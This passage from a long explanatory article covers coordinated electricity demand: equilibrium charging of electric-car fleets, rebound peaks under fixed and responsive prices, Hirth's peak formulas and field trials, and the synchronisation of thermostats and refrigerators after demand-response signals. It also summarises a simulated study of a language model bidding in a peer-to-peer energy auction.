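Suppose a fleet of cars needs 60 kWh and has two hours to charge. Other customers will use 50 kW in the first hour and 70 kW in the second, and the price in cents is one tenth of the total load in kW. Without the cars, the prices would be 5 and 7 cents, so every controller plans to charge in the first hour. That would raise the first-hour load to 110 kW and the price to 11 cents, against 7 cents in the second hour. If every controller then moves its car to the second hour, the prices become 5 and 13 cents, so they all move back in the next round and the plans never settle.

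The solution is to move only part of the load each time. Suppose the fleet moves 2.5 kWh for every cent of difference in price between the two hours. Starting from prices of 11 and 7 cents, it moves 10 kWh, then 5, then 2.5. The price difference halves each time, and both hours approach 90 kW and 9 cents. At that point no driver can save money by changing one car's plan, which makes the result a *Nash equilibrium*. It also fills the dip in overnight demand, an effect engineers call *valley filling*. Published methods similarly slow the changes by adding a small penalty to each car's cost when its plan departs from the fleet's average or its own previous plan.

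Mathematicians and engineers have proved that such exchanges can work for large groups. *Decentralized Charging Control for Large Populations of Plug-in Electric Vehicles* (Ma, Callaway and Hiskens, 2010) showed that under mild conditions there is exactly one Nash equilibrium, that it almost fills the valley, and that the charging plans converge to it if a further condition holds. The later journal paper, *Decentralized charging control of large populations of plug-in electric vehicles* (Ma, Callaway and Hiskens, 2013), models cars that each minimise their own cost and affect one another only through a common price. The equilibrium is calculated for an infinite number of cars, so each car's own effect is negligible. According to Hirth's review, Gan, Topcu and Low (2013) proved that charging plans also converge to valley filling when the cars respond to a broadcast price.

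Mohsenian-Rad and colleagues (2010) treated household scheduling as a game in which the price depends on everyone's total load. Hirth reports their main result, that the households' separate decisions minimise the cost of the whole system at the Nash equilibrium. This is possible because the billing rule charges each household in proportion to its energy use. A household that uses 10 per cent of the energy always pays 10 per cent of the total cost, so it can lower its bill by rescheduling only if the total cost falls. If a new schedule cuts the total from $50 to $45, this household's bill falls from $5 to $4.50.

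These proofs depend on conditions that real devices often break:

- **Accurate plans.** The coordinator can only add up the plans it receives. A controller might misreport its plan to get a better price, but the Ohio air conditioners, which drew more than they bid, show that the total can be wrong without any cheating.
- **Enough rounds.** Every round needs a reply from every controller, or a rule for missing replies. Connections in the Olympic Peninsula homes were sometimes unreliable, and the Ohio auction left out bids that arrived late.
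- **Slow changes.** In the example, other customers' 50 and 70 kW stay the same while the cars negotiate. If the weather or demand changes before the plans settle, the cars are working towards an outdated answer.
- **A known population.** A car that plugs in at 1 a.m. was not in the plan. On a street with ten cars, each one is also a large part of the total, unlike a car in an infinite fleet.

Shifting electricity use to hours when national demand is low also does not protect a street's transformer. Hirth cites Liu and colleagues (2019), who added the limits of local networks and derived conditions under which the plans still converge.

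In a larger field project, the Pacific Northwest Smart Grid Demonstration, points on the grid exchanged forecasts. Every five minutes, each point, or node, predicted the cost of electricity there and the energy that would flow to or from each neighbouring node over a series of future intervals, according to IEEE Electrification Magazine (2016). The system ran for two years. Xconomy's *Northwest Smart Grid Demo Shows Promise, Need for Better Data* (2015) reports that in an accompanying IBM simulation, peak power costs fell by 4 per cent when 30 per cent of demand could respond. Greentech Media's *Results From the World’s Biggest Transactive Energy Test* reports that the operators mostly shut the nodes down after the experiment.

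### Coordination within a building or street

Devices can also take turns without a price. Kevin Kircher, an engineer at Purdue University, proposes that air conditioners share an "urgency score" based on how badly each home needs cooling. Those with the highest scores would switch on first, up to a preset limit on their combined power, and the calculation would repeat every minute or two. ASME's *Talking Devices Could Reduce Odds of Electrical Grid Breakdowns* describes the idea but reports no field result. The score ranks homes much as bids do in the three-house auction, except that a household cannot raise its rank by paying more.

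The messages could travel through the devices' existing internet connections or over a local radio network. Within one house, a water heater could wait for another appliance to finish, which might spare the owner an expensive upgrade to the electrical supply. The same method could protect a transformer that serves a street. Kircher thinks small groups would benefit most, because air conditioners across a whole city are unlikely to switch on together by chance, unless a shared price or command synchronises them.

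In the Olympic Peninsula office building, heating and cooling zones bid against one another for a limited supply of conditioned air. Each zone's bid depended on the gap between its actual and desired temperatures, and the winning zones received more air through their dampers.

### Trading between households, and language models as bidders

In *peer-to-peer trading*, a household with spare solar power sells it to a neighbour. Suppose the utility buys solar power at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and sells power at 20 cents. Both households do better if they trade at any price in between. At 14 cents, the buyer saves 6 cents per kilowatt-hour and the seller earns 4 cents more.

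Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub (2026), in *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets*, simulated a peer-to-peer energy market with ten buyers and ten sellers over 100 daily auctions. The software ranked bids from highest to lowest and offers from lowest to highest, then paired them in order for as long as the bid was at least as high as the offer. It set the price midway between the last matched bid and offer. Unmatched households traded with the utility at 10 or 20 cents.

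In one version, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini chose every bid. Its prompt included whether it was buying or selling, the utility's two prices, and its own bids and rewards from the last ten rounds. It had to recommend a price to maximise its surplus over future rounds and briefly explain its choice. The researchers compared the model with random bidding and with a simple learning rule that usually repeated its most successful price and sometimes tried another at random.

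The language model traded more energy in roughly the first 40 rounds, while the learning rule was still trying out bad prices. After that, the two traded similar amounts. But the price in the language-model market rose from about 14 to 18 cents, past the theoretical equilibrium of 15 cents, and was still rising at the end. The learning rule's price settled at about 16.5 cents. At 18 cents, the buyer saves only 2 cents and the seller gains 8.

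Lotfi and colleagues say prices rose because a buyer who fails to trade pays 20 cents, which let sellers keep raising their prices. This explanation seems incomplete, because a seller who fails to trade receives only 10 cents, which buyers could have used to push prices down. The experiment doesn't show why the sellers gained the advantage, or whether another model or prompt would produce the same result.

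In a second test, the researchers raised both of the utility's prices by 7 cents and mixed the three types of bidder. The learning rule did worse than random bidding, while the language model did about as well as before. However, the language model's prompt included the new price limits, and the random bidder used the new range. The learning rule still favoured prices that had worked in the old market. Some of the language model's advantage may therefore come from having the new limits rather than from better reasoning.

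Lotfi and colleagues believe theirs is the first design in which a language model bids on its own in an energy auction between households. They tested it only in simulation. They also identify an obstacle to using it in homes, because the most capable models run in the cloud and would need household data, while a model small enough to run on a home device may reason less well.

*Large Language Models integration in Smart Grids* (2025) suggests more open-ended bargaining, in which language models would negotiate and draft power purchase agreements, the long-term contracts under which a customer buys electricity from a generator. It presents this as a possible use, not as an experiment. Such bargaining would be harder to check than the auctions above. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) explains that in conventional automated negotiation, each agent has an explicit formula for its preferences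 and follows a fixed protocol. A language model may instead use persuasion, concessions or appeals to fairness, which could help with complicated deals but makes the outcome less predictable.

A language model can also handle the conversation with the user without controlling the bidding. Jonah and colleagues describe home systems in which the model extracts the user's requirements from a dialogue and passes them to a conventional optimiser. In the three-house auction, a model could likewise turn "keep the bedroom cool tonight" into a desired temperature and a comfort setting. The thermostat's formula would still calculate the bid, so an engineer could check that the same room temperature, settings, average price and σ always produced the same bid.

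## When do devices that follow the same price or schedule create a new peak?

Demand on a residential street usually peaks in the evening. If many devices move their use to another hour together, demand in that hour can exceed the old peak. Researchers often call this *new peak* a rebound peak. Devices can create one without bidding, learning or even reading a price if their timers are set to the same time.

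### Thermostats on factory settings

In *Unintended consequences of smart thermostats in the transition to electrified heating* (2022), Zachary Lee and Max Zhang of Cornell University examined winter data from ecobee thermostats in more than 2,200 New York State homes. The owners had agreed to share their data, and most used the factory settings. Many smart thermostats lower the temperature at night and raise it again before the household wakes. If hundreds of them do this at 6 a.m., demand peaks at 6:05, according to Nanowerk's *Smart thermostats inadvertently strain electric power grids* (2022).

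Neighbours' heating systems normally run at different times. But when their thermostats all switch to a warmer setting at 6 a.m., every house is colder than its new setting, so all the systems start together and keep running. The street loses most of its load diversity until the houses have warmed up.

In 2022, the trade news site Utility Dive quoted the paper as finding that the average morning peak was 40 per cent higher than in earlier estimates of heating demand, which had left out the recovery from lower night settings. Nanowerk puts the increase in peak demand at nearly 50 per cent. The 40 per cent figure is safer to use because it is quoted from the paper, but it is relative to other researchers' estimates, not to the same homes on a different schedule. The households saved only 5 to 8 per cent of their energy, while Lee put the thermostats' potential savings at 25 to 30 per cent.

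The heating pattern comes from real homes, but the strain on the grid is a projection. Zhang said in 2022 that the problem had not yet appeared because few homes had heat pumps. At the time, New York's grid operator expected winter demand to overtake summer demand in the mid-2030s. Zhang thought random delays could easily keep heating systems from starting at the same moment, and Cornell already used such delays in its graduate housing. He worried more that the heating starts before dawn, when solar panels produce nothing.

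### One cheap hour

Controllers that follow the same price have a reason to choose the same hour. Suppose 100 German homes share a transformer and their load has never exceeded 169 kW. Fifty of them buy electric cars with 11 kW chargers, and every charger's software schedules charging for 4 a.m., the cheapest hour of the night. The homes' other load is only 78 kW at that time, but the cars add 550 kW. The transformer carries 628 kW, nearly four times the old peak, even though a typical day's driving needs less than an hour of charging.

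*Herding* occurs when many controllers take the same action because they receive the same signal. In *Why Smart Appliances May Result in a Stupid Energy Grid?*, Nardelli and Kühnlenz (2017) attribute it to engineers each programming an appliance to react to a signal as though everything else will stay the same.

*Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* (Hirth, 2026) reviewed 38 simulations of electric cars charging in response to prices on local grids. Almost all of them produced a new peak, typically before 20 per cent of households had an electric car. On a simulated Massachusetts feeder, the new peak exceeded the old one at 15 per cent adoption and was 60 per cent higher than the old one at 50 per cent adoption. A study of 3,043 circuits in Northern California found a spike at midnight, when the tariff drops, and estimated that grid upgrades would cost a total of between $1 billion and more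 than $10 billion by 2050.

The 628 kW example assumes that every car charges on the same night, but most cars don't need to. Unterluggauer and colleagues simulated a fully electric car fleet in Frederiksberg, Denmark, with home charging starting at midnight. When drivers charged on different days, this raised the peak by less than 32 per cent, about as much as uncontrolled charging did. If they all charged on the same day, the peak rose by 183 to 215 per cent and 108 to 178 of the district's 284 transformers overloaded.

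Prices could also lead drivers to plug in on the same nights. Brockmann and colleagues modelled Norwegian drivers and calculated the *coincidence factor*, the inverse of the diversity factor, which is higher when more of the cars charge at once. For 100 cars, it was 20 per cent under a flat price and 31 per cent when software chose the cheapest hours after a driver had plugged in. It rose to 46 per cent when drivers also waited for a cheap night to plug in, and to 54 per cent in the extreme case.

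### The price moves too

Lion Hirth of the Hertie School in Berlin challenged this literature in a series of papers between September and November 2026. He objected that 34 of the 38 car simulations use a wholesale price set in advance, which stays the same however many cars charge. In *The overlooked price feedback* (2026), he found the same in all 18 home battery simulations he reviewed.

One car can charge at 3 a.m. for 8 cents per kilowatt-hour without affecting the price, but if a few million cars do the same, power stations with higher running costs have to start up. The 3 a.m. price then rises until some of the cars could charge for less at 2 or 4 a.m. This *price feedback* continues until the price is the same in all the hours when the fleet charges, and no driver can save money by charging at a different hour.

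Retailers usually publish real-time prices the day before, and those prices don't change when the cars respond to them, so the feedback from charging to price has to work through expectations. A retailer that expects its customers' cars to charge at 3 a.m. buys more power for that hour in the day-ahead auction, which raises the price before the customers see it. If the retailer ignores the cars, it buys too little and has to pay the *imbalance price*, the charge for deviating from a declared schedule. Traders who notice the pattern can also profit by buying for 3 a.m. the day before. The published price should therefore eventually reflect the charging it will cause.

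### Two formulas for a street's peak

Hirth's analytical model calculates the peak for a street with home batteries. If the price is fixed, every battery charges at full power in the cheapest hour:

new peak = B + Xp

B is the background load, which is what the street draws in that hour apart from the batteries. X is the number of batteries and p is the rated power of each.

If the price responds, the formula becomes:

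new peak = B + s√(rE)

Here B is the background load in the hour when national *residual load* is lowest. Residual load is the country's electricity demand minus its wind and solar generation. E is the energy that all price-following devices in the country use to charge that night, and s is the street's share of that energy. The gradient r is the rate, in gigawatts per hour, at which residual load falls to its lowest point and then rises.

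The square root comes from the geometry of a triangle. Plotted over the night, residual load forms a V. The batteries fill the V from the bottom up to a level line, because equal prices across the charging hours require equal residual load in those hours. If they fill it to a depth of D gigawatts, the filled part is a triangle with height D and base 2D/r, so its area is D²/r. That area equals the energy charged, E, so D = √(rE). D is also the total charging power of the country's devices at the bottom of the V, and the street draws a share s of it.

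The German base case has 190,000 identical streets of 100 homes. On each street, 50 homes have a battery that stores 8 kWh and charges at 4 kW, so the total storage E is 76 GWh. On the night that matters most, r is 3.9 GW per hour. The depth is then √(3.9 × 76), or about 17 GW, which is 91 kW per street.

| | Fixed price | Price responds |
|---|---|---|
| Background load, B | 78 kW (January 10, 4 a.m.) | 68 kW (December 10, 5 a.m.) |
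| Battery charging | 50 × 4 kW = 200 kW | 91 kW |
| **New peak by formula** | **278 kW** | **159 kW** |
| Peak in the full simulation | 278 kW | 163 kW |

The street's old peak was 169 kW, so the same batteries push demand above it in one case and keep demand below it in the other.

The second formula has no term for battery power or for the steepness of the price curve. Doubling battery power to 8 kW would raise the fixed-price peak to 478 kW, but with feedback the batteries would still spread their charging over the same hours. A steeper curve raises night prices, but the same amount of energy still has to fit into the same V.

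The close match with the simulation is less impressive than it looks. The model cannot predict which night will be the worst, so Hirth took that night and its gradient from the data behind the simulation. A median winter night has a gradient of only 1.9. He also left large-scale storage out of E, although the simulation contains 60 GWh of it. Including it would lower the predicted peak to 136 kW, well short of the simulated 163 kW. His reason is that home batteries in the simulation will pay slightly more for night-time power, which pushes the large storage out of the cheap hours. With different cost assumptions, the large storage could charge first. The formula therefore explains the simulation's low peak but cannot show that a real market would produce one.

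It shows where the feedback stops protecting a street. If only half of the 190,000 streets have batteries, E halves and the share of each of those streets doubles. Battery charging there rises from 91 to 128 kW and the peak rises to 196 kW, above the old peak. If only one street has batteries, they have almost no effect on the national price, and the street's peak is 278 kW again.

### Half of all homes with a price-following car

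Cars are a harder test because they charge at higher power and store more energy. Hirth's car simulation follows a street of 100 German homes hour by hour through 2025. Half of the homes have a car with a 60 kWh battery and an 11 kW charger, and software minimises each household's bill. Another 20 cars charge without control in every scenario. Scaled up to all of Germany, the controlled fleet has 9.5 million cars with 105 GW of charging power.

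The street's import peak rises by 260 per cent with fixed prices and by 5 per cent with price feedback. Hirth measures the peak as the average of the highest 1 per cent of hours in the year, since a transformer can tolerate a short overload. Both increases exclude the growth that would be in proportion to the cars' extra electricity use.

That last adjustment matters for the transformer, which has to carry everything the street uses, including the 18 per cent that the cars add to consumption. In his battery paper, Hirth reports results for nearly the same cars without the adjustment, and the peak rises by 324 per cent with fixed prices and 24 per cent with feedback. On this street, that means a rise from 143 kW to roughly 600 kW with fixed prices or 180 kW with feedback. Feedback still prevents most of the increase, but the 5 per cent figure understates the load on the transformer.

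The 260 per cent figure comes from the base case, in which the cars can sell power back to the grid. With fixed prices, they sell more than two-thirds of what they charge. When the cars can only charge, fixed prices raise the adjusted peak by 119 per cent, and feedback lowers it by 6 per cent. These figures are a better guide for a street where the cars cannot discharge.

Four earlier simulations of car charging let the price respond to demand, and all four found lower peaks than fixed-price studies with similar numbers of cars, though their results were less reassuring than Hirth's. Verzijlbergh and colleagues found that cost-minimising charging raised the peak on a Dutch cable by 47 per cent with 15 GW of wind power in the system, compared with 35 per cent for uncontrolled charging. With 2 GW of wind, the new peak did not occur. Salah and colleagues found more overloaded Swiss substations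 under a dynamic tariff than under a flat one when there was a lot of renewable power. In a German study by Lilienkamp and colleagues, feedback greatly reduced the national charging peak, but up to 7.8 GW of charging still had to move to protect local transformers in 2030. Flath and Gottwalt eliminated the peak, but their price followed the load of a single microgrid of 900 homes, so it responded directly to the local peak.

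### Which assumptions matter

Hirth's paper is still awaiting peer review. He reran the simulation dozens of times, usually changing one assumption at a time. These are some of the results for the adjusted import peak:

| Change to the base case | Fixed price | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| None | +260% | +5% |
| Software plans one day ahead instead of a month | +259% | +3% |
| Price half as sensitive to load | +263% | +18% |
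| Single highest hour of the year | +215% | +18% |
| Measured household loads from Zurich | +344% | +41% |
| Cars on half of the streets | +260% | +42% |
| Cars on a quarter of the streets | +260% | +78% |
| German power system of 2035 | +264% | +43% |

The base case gives the software perfect foresight of prices, driving and sunshine for a month, and cutting this to a day changes almost nothing. Foresight of prices a day ahead is realistic because retailers publish them. But the software is still given each car's exact departure time, and none of the runs include wrong departure times.

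Uneven adoption has a much larger effect. If the cars are concentrated on a quarter of the streets, the adjusted peak rises by 78 per cent, and with the growth in consumption added back, it is roughly double the original load. The assumption of even adoption is also the one most likely to fail, since Hirth himself expects clusters in affluent suburbs. The measured Zurich loads are another reason for caution, because their evening peak is more pronounced than that of the synthetic German loads. A real suburb could easily combine several of these conditions, but each run changes only one, so the results don't show how large the combined peak would be.

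The simulation's weakest assumption is that retailers always correctly predict how their customers will charge. In every run, it calculates prices that already include the fleet's response, then has every household charge exactly as its retailer expected. Hirth mentions anecdotal evidence that today's retailers do not anticipate what price-following cars will do.

Even a well-informed retailer may struggle to predict when the fleet will charge. Once the fleet has evened out the price from 1 to 5 a.m., charging costs the same in each of those hours. If 3 a.m. is then a hundredth of a cent cheaper, identical devices may all choose it. The retailer learns from this and buys more for 3 a.m. the next day, which makes it the most expensive hour, and the fleet moves to another hour. Hirth describes this flipping in his battery paper. It is the same back-and-forth as in the two-hour charging example,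 except that each round takes a day and real cars charge in the meantime.

Differences between households reduce the problem. Cars come home at different times, and some charge from the owner's solar panels. Feedback also narrows the gap between cheap and expensive hours, so less charging is done purely to exploit price differences and more follows each household's routine. A retailer can avoid the flipping altogether by controlling the cars itself, as some British and Dutch suppliers do in return for cheaper charging. It can then charge the cars according to the plan it bid into the market.

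### Six studies of real charging

Hirth also summarises six studies that used field experiments or meter data, and five of them found new peaks.

In Alberta, Bailey and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with 202 electric car owners from July to December 2023. One group earned 3.5 cents for each kilowatt-hour they charged at home between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. or between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. The researchers grouped the cars in tens on "virtual transformers" with capacities of 12 to 24 kW. Four 7 kW chargers running at once would exceed even the higher limit. With this payment, overloads in the off-peak hours rose by 133 per cent, and total overloads more than doubled. A second treatment, managed charging, halved the overloads.

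Samende and colleagues (2025) took charging data from 96 British households whose electric cars were managed by an aggregator and applied it to simulated local networks. Electricity was cheapest from 11:30 p.m. to 5:30 a.m., and a new peak formed at around 1 a.m. once about 20 per cent of homes had an electric car. Above 30 per cent, this peak was higher than the evening one, eventually 2.4 times as high on a semi-urban network and 4.0 times as high on an urban one. The aggregator's control did not prevent this, so having one company manage the cars does not protect a transformer unless its software takes the transformer into account.

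The Belgian evidence comes from a much larger sample, but not from an experiment. Becker and colleagues combined 42,089 smart-meter records from Flanders in 2022, including 1,924 from homes with electric cars, into artificial feeders of 10 to 250 connections. In winter, feeders with high-power car charging peaked between 10 p.m. and 1 a.m., which the researchers attribute to the cheaper night tariff.

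All three studies used real charging behaviour, but they calculated the overloads on transformers or feeders that the cars did not share. Brylle and colleagues measured real equipment in Denmark, covering one residential substation with many electric cars for a week in April 2025 and industrial sites from 2023 to 2025. Of the times when load exceeded capacity, 76 per cent fell at night, when other demand and prices were low. Load reached 50 per cent above the transformer's rating. This is the most direct evidence of strain, although one week at one residential substation is a small sample.

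The fifth study with a new peak is a Dutch trial by van Montfoort and colleagues of 600 households with car chargers. It tested an extra fee on consumption above 5 kW. In one version the fee applied only from 5 p.m. to 2 a.m., and car charging moved to after 2 a.m. In groups of ten homes, the new overloads outweighed the relief earlier in the evening. The version that applied around the clock had no such effect, which suggests the 2 a.m. cut-off caused the new peak.

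The exception is an experiment by Brinkel and colleagues with public chargers on five local grids in Utrecht. The operator followed day-ahead prices but also paid a network charge that depended on the transformer's load, with a cap on charging in the cheap tiers. The share of time with an overloaded transformer fell from 1.6 to 1.3 per cent.

### How much do fixed windows explain?

Four of the five studies with new peaks (the British, Canadian, Belgian and Dutch ones) tested cheap periods that were set in advance, so charging at 1 a.m. could not raise the 1 a.m. price, however many cars charged then. Hirth's first formula applies to time-of-use tariffs for this reason, and it predicts a new peak once enough homes take part. These results therefore don't contradict him. They are good evidence for B + Xp, but they don't test B + s√(rE).

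Home batteries can also create a new peak. In a British trial with 708 installations in low-income homes, which Hirth lists in his battery paper, electricity was cheapest from 2 to 5 a.m. The average household's imports from the grid peaked at 2 a.m., about 40 per cent higher than the evening peak had been before the batteries were installed.

Denmark is harder to classify. Customers there paid an hourly market price plus a network charge that followed a fixed timetable, and both were low at night. The network charge can lead cars to charge at the same time even if the market price responds to demand. In one of Hirth's simulations, a time-of-use tariff calculated from the feedback prices produced the same peak as fixed prices. The Danish overloads could have come from the network charge, from the market price (if too few cars were following it to change it), or from both. The data cannot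 separate these causes.

The Utrecht result doesn't support the feedback theory either, because the operator had a separate incentive to protect the transformer. A 2026 study by Ovaere and Vergouwen is a closer test. According to Hirth's literature review, it found that real-time prices raised individual households' peaks but had limited effects at grid level. Hirth would predict this pattern, but it could also appear because few neighbours were on the tariff.

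Fixed windows therefore explain most of the apparent conflict. The remaining disagreement is about a situation nobody has yet observed, in which a large share of a country's homes follow real-time prices and retailers have learned to anticipate them. Price feedback doesn't protect a street that adopts early until the national fleet is large enough to move the price. In the German case, price-following storage across the country would have to charge about 19 GWh in a night before home batteries began to charge below full power.

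## What happens when thousands of thermostats are turned down together and then released?

In a demand response event, a utility or aggregator deliberately synchronizes devices, which a cheap night tariff does by accident. For example, it might raise the settings of thousands of thermostats at once on a hot afternoon. When the event ends, every house is warmer than its owner wants, and the air conditioners all run at once to cool them, causing a surge in demand called the *post-event rebound*.

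### One event from start to finish

The household usually gets a warning. ecobee's *grid resiliency* page describes an alert on the thermostat and in the app, then the automatic adjustment, then a thank-you email. Some programmes also cool the house by a degree or two for up to an hour beforehand (*pre-cooling*). The thermostat then moves to a higher setting, which for customers of the Wisconsin utility We Energies can be up to 4 °F (2.2 °C) above normal for at most four hours, according to TMJ4's *Customers weigh comfort against savings in We Energies Smart Thermostat program*.

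We Energies customers can override the change without losing their reward, but one told TMJ4 she had seen a warning on her thermostat that she might lose it. She left the setting alone and later saw 83 °F (28 °C) on the display. She normally kept the house at 75 °F.

Bourg, Godinez and colleagues, in *Beyond Automation* (2026), found little support for the claim, common in utilities' evaluations, that pre-cooling keeps people comfortable and so prevents overrides. The aggregator Olivine, where most of them work, ran 54 events in 63 Californian homes between February 2023 and July 2025. In two summers it compared days with and without pre-cooling. Slightly more households overrode their thermostats on the pre-cooled days, nearly always during the warm period that followed. In interviews, participants said they were more sensitive to the warmth after the house had been cold. With so few homes,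 the results give reason to doubt the claim but don't disprove it.

People who overrode an event tended to set their thermostats about a degree cooler than before it began. Such a home probably draws more power for a while than if the aggregator had not adjusted its thermostat.

### Why one command lines the compressors up

In an invented example, 1,000 identical houses each have a 3 kW air conditioner and a thermostat set to 23 °C. The compressor starts at 23.25 °C and stops at 22.75 °C. Each house warms by 1.5 °C an hour with the compressor off and cools at the same rate with it on, so the compressor alternates between 20 minutes on and 20 minutes off. Because the houses are at scattered points in this 40-minute cycle, about 500 compressors are running at any moment, and the group draws about 1.5 MW.

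Now the aggregator raises every thermostat setting by 2 degrees for an hour. Every house is cooler than its new range, so all the compressors stop.

| Time since the start | What the compressors do | Total load |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Half are running | 1.5 MW |
| 0–60 minutes | All stay off while the houses warm | 0 |
| 60–120 minutes | Settings return to normal and all run | 3 MW |
| 120–140 minutes | They reach 22.75 °C and stop, one after another | Falls from 3 MW to 0 |
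| 140–160 minutes | They reach 23.25 °C and start again | Rises from 0 to 3 MW |

The rebound lasts an hour and uses as much extra energy as the event saved. (A real house uses slightly less, because a warm house takes in less heat from outside.) The load then keeps swinging between zero and 3 MW, although the commands have stopped.

The swing continues because the houses now span only 20 minutes of their 40-minute cycle, so at times all the compressors run at once and at other times none do. Before the event, some houses at exactly 23 °C were warming up while others were cooling down, half a cycle apart. The command switched off every compressor, which put those houses in the same state, and they stayed in step afterwards.

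In a longer event, load would rise again before the release. After 80 minutes, the first houses reach 25.25 °C, the top of their new range, and their compressors start. Twenty minutes later, all 1,000 are running while the event is still under way. Real houses differ too much to produce such a sharp peak, but the saving does fade. Bourg and colleagues reviewed evaluations of three Californian utilities' programmes and found the largest reduction in the first hour and a steep decline afterwards.

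### What scatters them again

Identical houses would stay in step indefinitely. Real houses drift apart because their cycles differ in length. If the lengths vary around 40 minutes with a bell-shaped spread, a standard calculation gives the share of the swing that remains after n cycles:

remaining share ≈ e^(−2π²(vn)²)

Here v is the standard deviation of the cycle length as a fraction of the average. With v at 10 per cent, about a sixth of the swing remains after three cycles, or two hours, and the load varies only between about 1.3 and 1.7 MW. With v at 2 per cent, the same decay takes ten hours. A new estate of identical houses with identical heat pumps would therefore stay in step much longer than an old street of mixed houses. Opened doors and passing clouds make homes fall out of step sooner, and an aggregator can add to this effect by releasing homes at random times.

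A second command within those hours reaches a fleet that is still partly synchronised. *A Phase Model Approach for Thermostatically Controlled Load Demand Response* (2018) concludes that unwanted synchronisation is probably the main limit on how much such a fleet can help the grid, and for how long.

The effect is well established in models. Bendtsen and Sridharan (2013) note in *Efficient Desynchronization of Thermostatically Controlled Loads* that even small changes of setting can cause these oscillations if all the devices receive them at the same moment. Hinrichs, Vogel and Sonnenschein describe the same pattern in simulated household refrigerators, whose total load rose and fell periodically after the control signal synchronized them.

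Cooling equipment can also synchronize without a command. *Stochastic Analysis of Synchronization in a Supermarket Refrigeration System* (Leth, Wisniewski and colleagues, 2015) reports that the valves feeding refrigerant to separate supermarket display cases often open and close at exactly the same time. In their model, less precise temperature measurements made this rarer, because each error moves one valve's switching time slightly away from the others'.

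### Auctions that keep the swing going

After a single event, the houses eventually drift out of step because they differ from one another. An auction sends a new signal every five minutes and can bring them back into step as fast as they drift apart. In *Load Synchronization and Sustained Oscillations Induced by Transactive Control*, Nazir and Hiskens (2017) simulated 1,000 air conditioners that bid for power much like the three houses in the earlier example. An air conditioner ran only if its thermostat called for cooling and its bid was at least as high as the price. The feeder could carry 70 per cent of the power the air conditioners would draw if they all ran at once.

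In the first test, the base price, before any increase for a feeder shortage, was $42 per megawatt-hour for six hours. Most thermostats bid less than that, so the houses warmed, and after about 200 minutes their temperatures had converged. The base price then dropped to $20. Nearly all the thermostats called for cooling, but the auction raised the price enough to keep total load at the feeder's limit, and the load stayed flat for several hours. When the base price fell again, to $9, total load began to swing widely and repeatedly hit the limit.

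At $9, the price was below the usual range of bids, so it no longer limited the air conditioners. They returned to their ordinary cycles, which the earlier high price had synchronized. The high price had worked like a long demand response event that ended when the price fell to $9.

Different temperature preferences did not prevent this. A bid depends on how far a room is from its set temperature, so a house set to 21 °C and another set to 24 °C bid alike when both are one degree too warm. Variety in the bidding formulas matters more. In a second test, the formulas differed only slightly and the price moved between $20 and $30. Many bids lay close together, so a small change in price switched a large group on or off.

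The feeder limit also made the load jump rapidly up and down. When the price alternated between $14 and $24, all the air conditioners would have started at each drop, but the auction kept the total within the limit, so groups with similar bids took turns. In the three-house example, taking turns was harmless because one house stopped as another started. With hundreds of houses, it is harmless only if the groups that start and stop are about the same size. Nazir and Hiskens also found that several groups, each in step internally, were enough to produce an irregular oscillation, even if the whole population was not in step.

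In these simulations, every air conditioner takes part and the price changes sharply by design. In the Ohio trial, only about a tenth of the households on the feeders were bidding, so even a perfectly synchronised swing in their cooling would have changed the feeders' total load only slightly.

### Refrigerators that respond to frequency

An appliance can also help the grid by measuring the frequency at its own socket, without receiving any message. If a power station fails and the frequency drops, each refrigerator raises its temperature range slightly, in proportion to the drop. Those that are already cold enough switch off, and demand falls within seconds. As the frequency recovers, the range moves back down, so many refrigerators are now too warm and start together. Their extra demand can push the frequency down again, which raises all their temperature ranges again.

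Refrigerators that follow a fixed rule tend to synchronise and overshoot when they recover. To address this, Angeli and Kountouriotis (2012), in *A Stochastic Approach to "Dynamic-Demand" Refrigerator Control*, designed controllers that switch at random, with probabilities chosen to give the required total power use. *Emergent synchronisation properties of a refrigerator demand side management system* (2013) reported synchronisation in a simulated island grid, although each refrigerator followed only a simple rule for switching off when grid frequency was low.

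Random switching has since become more practical. *Fast and Reliable Primary Frequency Reserves From Refrigerators with Decentralized Stochastic Control* (2016) adapts it to the minutes a compressor must wait before restarting, the extra power it draws when it starts and the warm air that enters when someone opens the door. Its simulations used recorded grid frequency.

Others dispute that randomness is needed. Webborn (2019), in *Natural Heterogeneity Prevents Synchronization of Fridges With Deterministic Frequency Control*, argues that the earlier warnings came from models of identical refrigerators, and that the ordinary differences between real ones stop them from synchronising. Kasis and Lestas (2020), in *Frequency Regulation with Thermostatically Controlled Loads*, object that randomised schemes respond with a delay, which matters most in an emergency. They propose that each appliance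 switch when the frequency crosses a set threshold, and prove that under certain conditions the appliances will not synchronise. In their simulation of a 140-node grid in north-eastern North America, this gave a better frequency response than existing schemes.

The risk depends largely on how alike the appliances are. Natural variety among old refrigerators protects them, but a regulation that put the same controller and temperature range into every new model would reduce that variety. None of these studies tested enough real refrigerators to move a grid's frequency, so none could observe the feedback loop that causes concern.

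### Air conditioners that follow a balancing signal

Air conditioners can also change their load by small, precise amounts. The University of Michigan's *Home AC units can balance the electrical grid without impacting comfort* describes a field test in about 100 homes in Austin, Texas. In four one-hour events, the air conditioners' total power had to follow a target that changed every two seconds. Power stations normally provide this service, called *frequency regulation*, to bring the grid back to 60 hertz.

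The central software made some compressors switch slightly earlier or later than they would have on their own, instead of moving every thermostat the same way, so most houses continued their cycles. Commands took effect within 10 seconds. The fleet's performance score was well above the industry's thresholds, although the university's account does not give the number. Indoor temperatures stayed within 1.6 °F (0.9 °C) of the setting. Households could override the control at any time, but in most events nobody did, and in one event there were two overrides.

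This is good evidence that coordination can preserve load diversity, but weaker evidence about a whole grid, because the researchers added simulated air conditioners to enlarge the fleet and 100 homes are far too few to affect the frequency in Texas. The team also had to install its own circuit board in each home because commercial thermostats do not let an outside company switch the compressor directly. With commercial thermostats, an aggregator can mostly only change the temperature setting, the cruder command in the 1,000-house example.

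*Using Residential AC Load Control in Grid Operations* (2013) describes an older trial in which the Californian utility PG&E sent nearly 2,000 homes 71 commands over two and a half months to shut their air-conditioning compressors down completely.

### How much of the fleet responds

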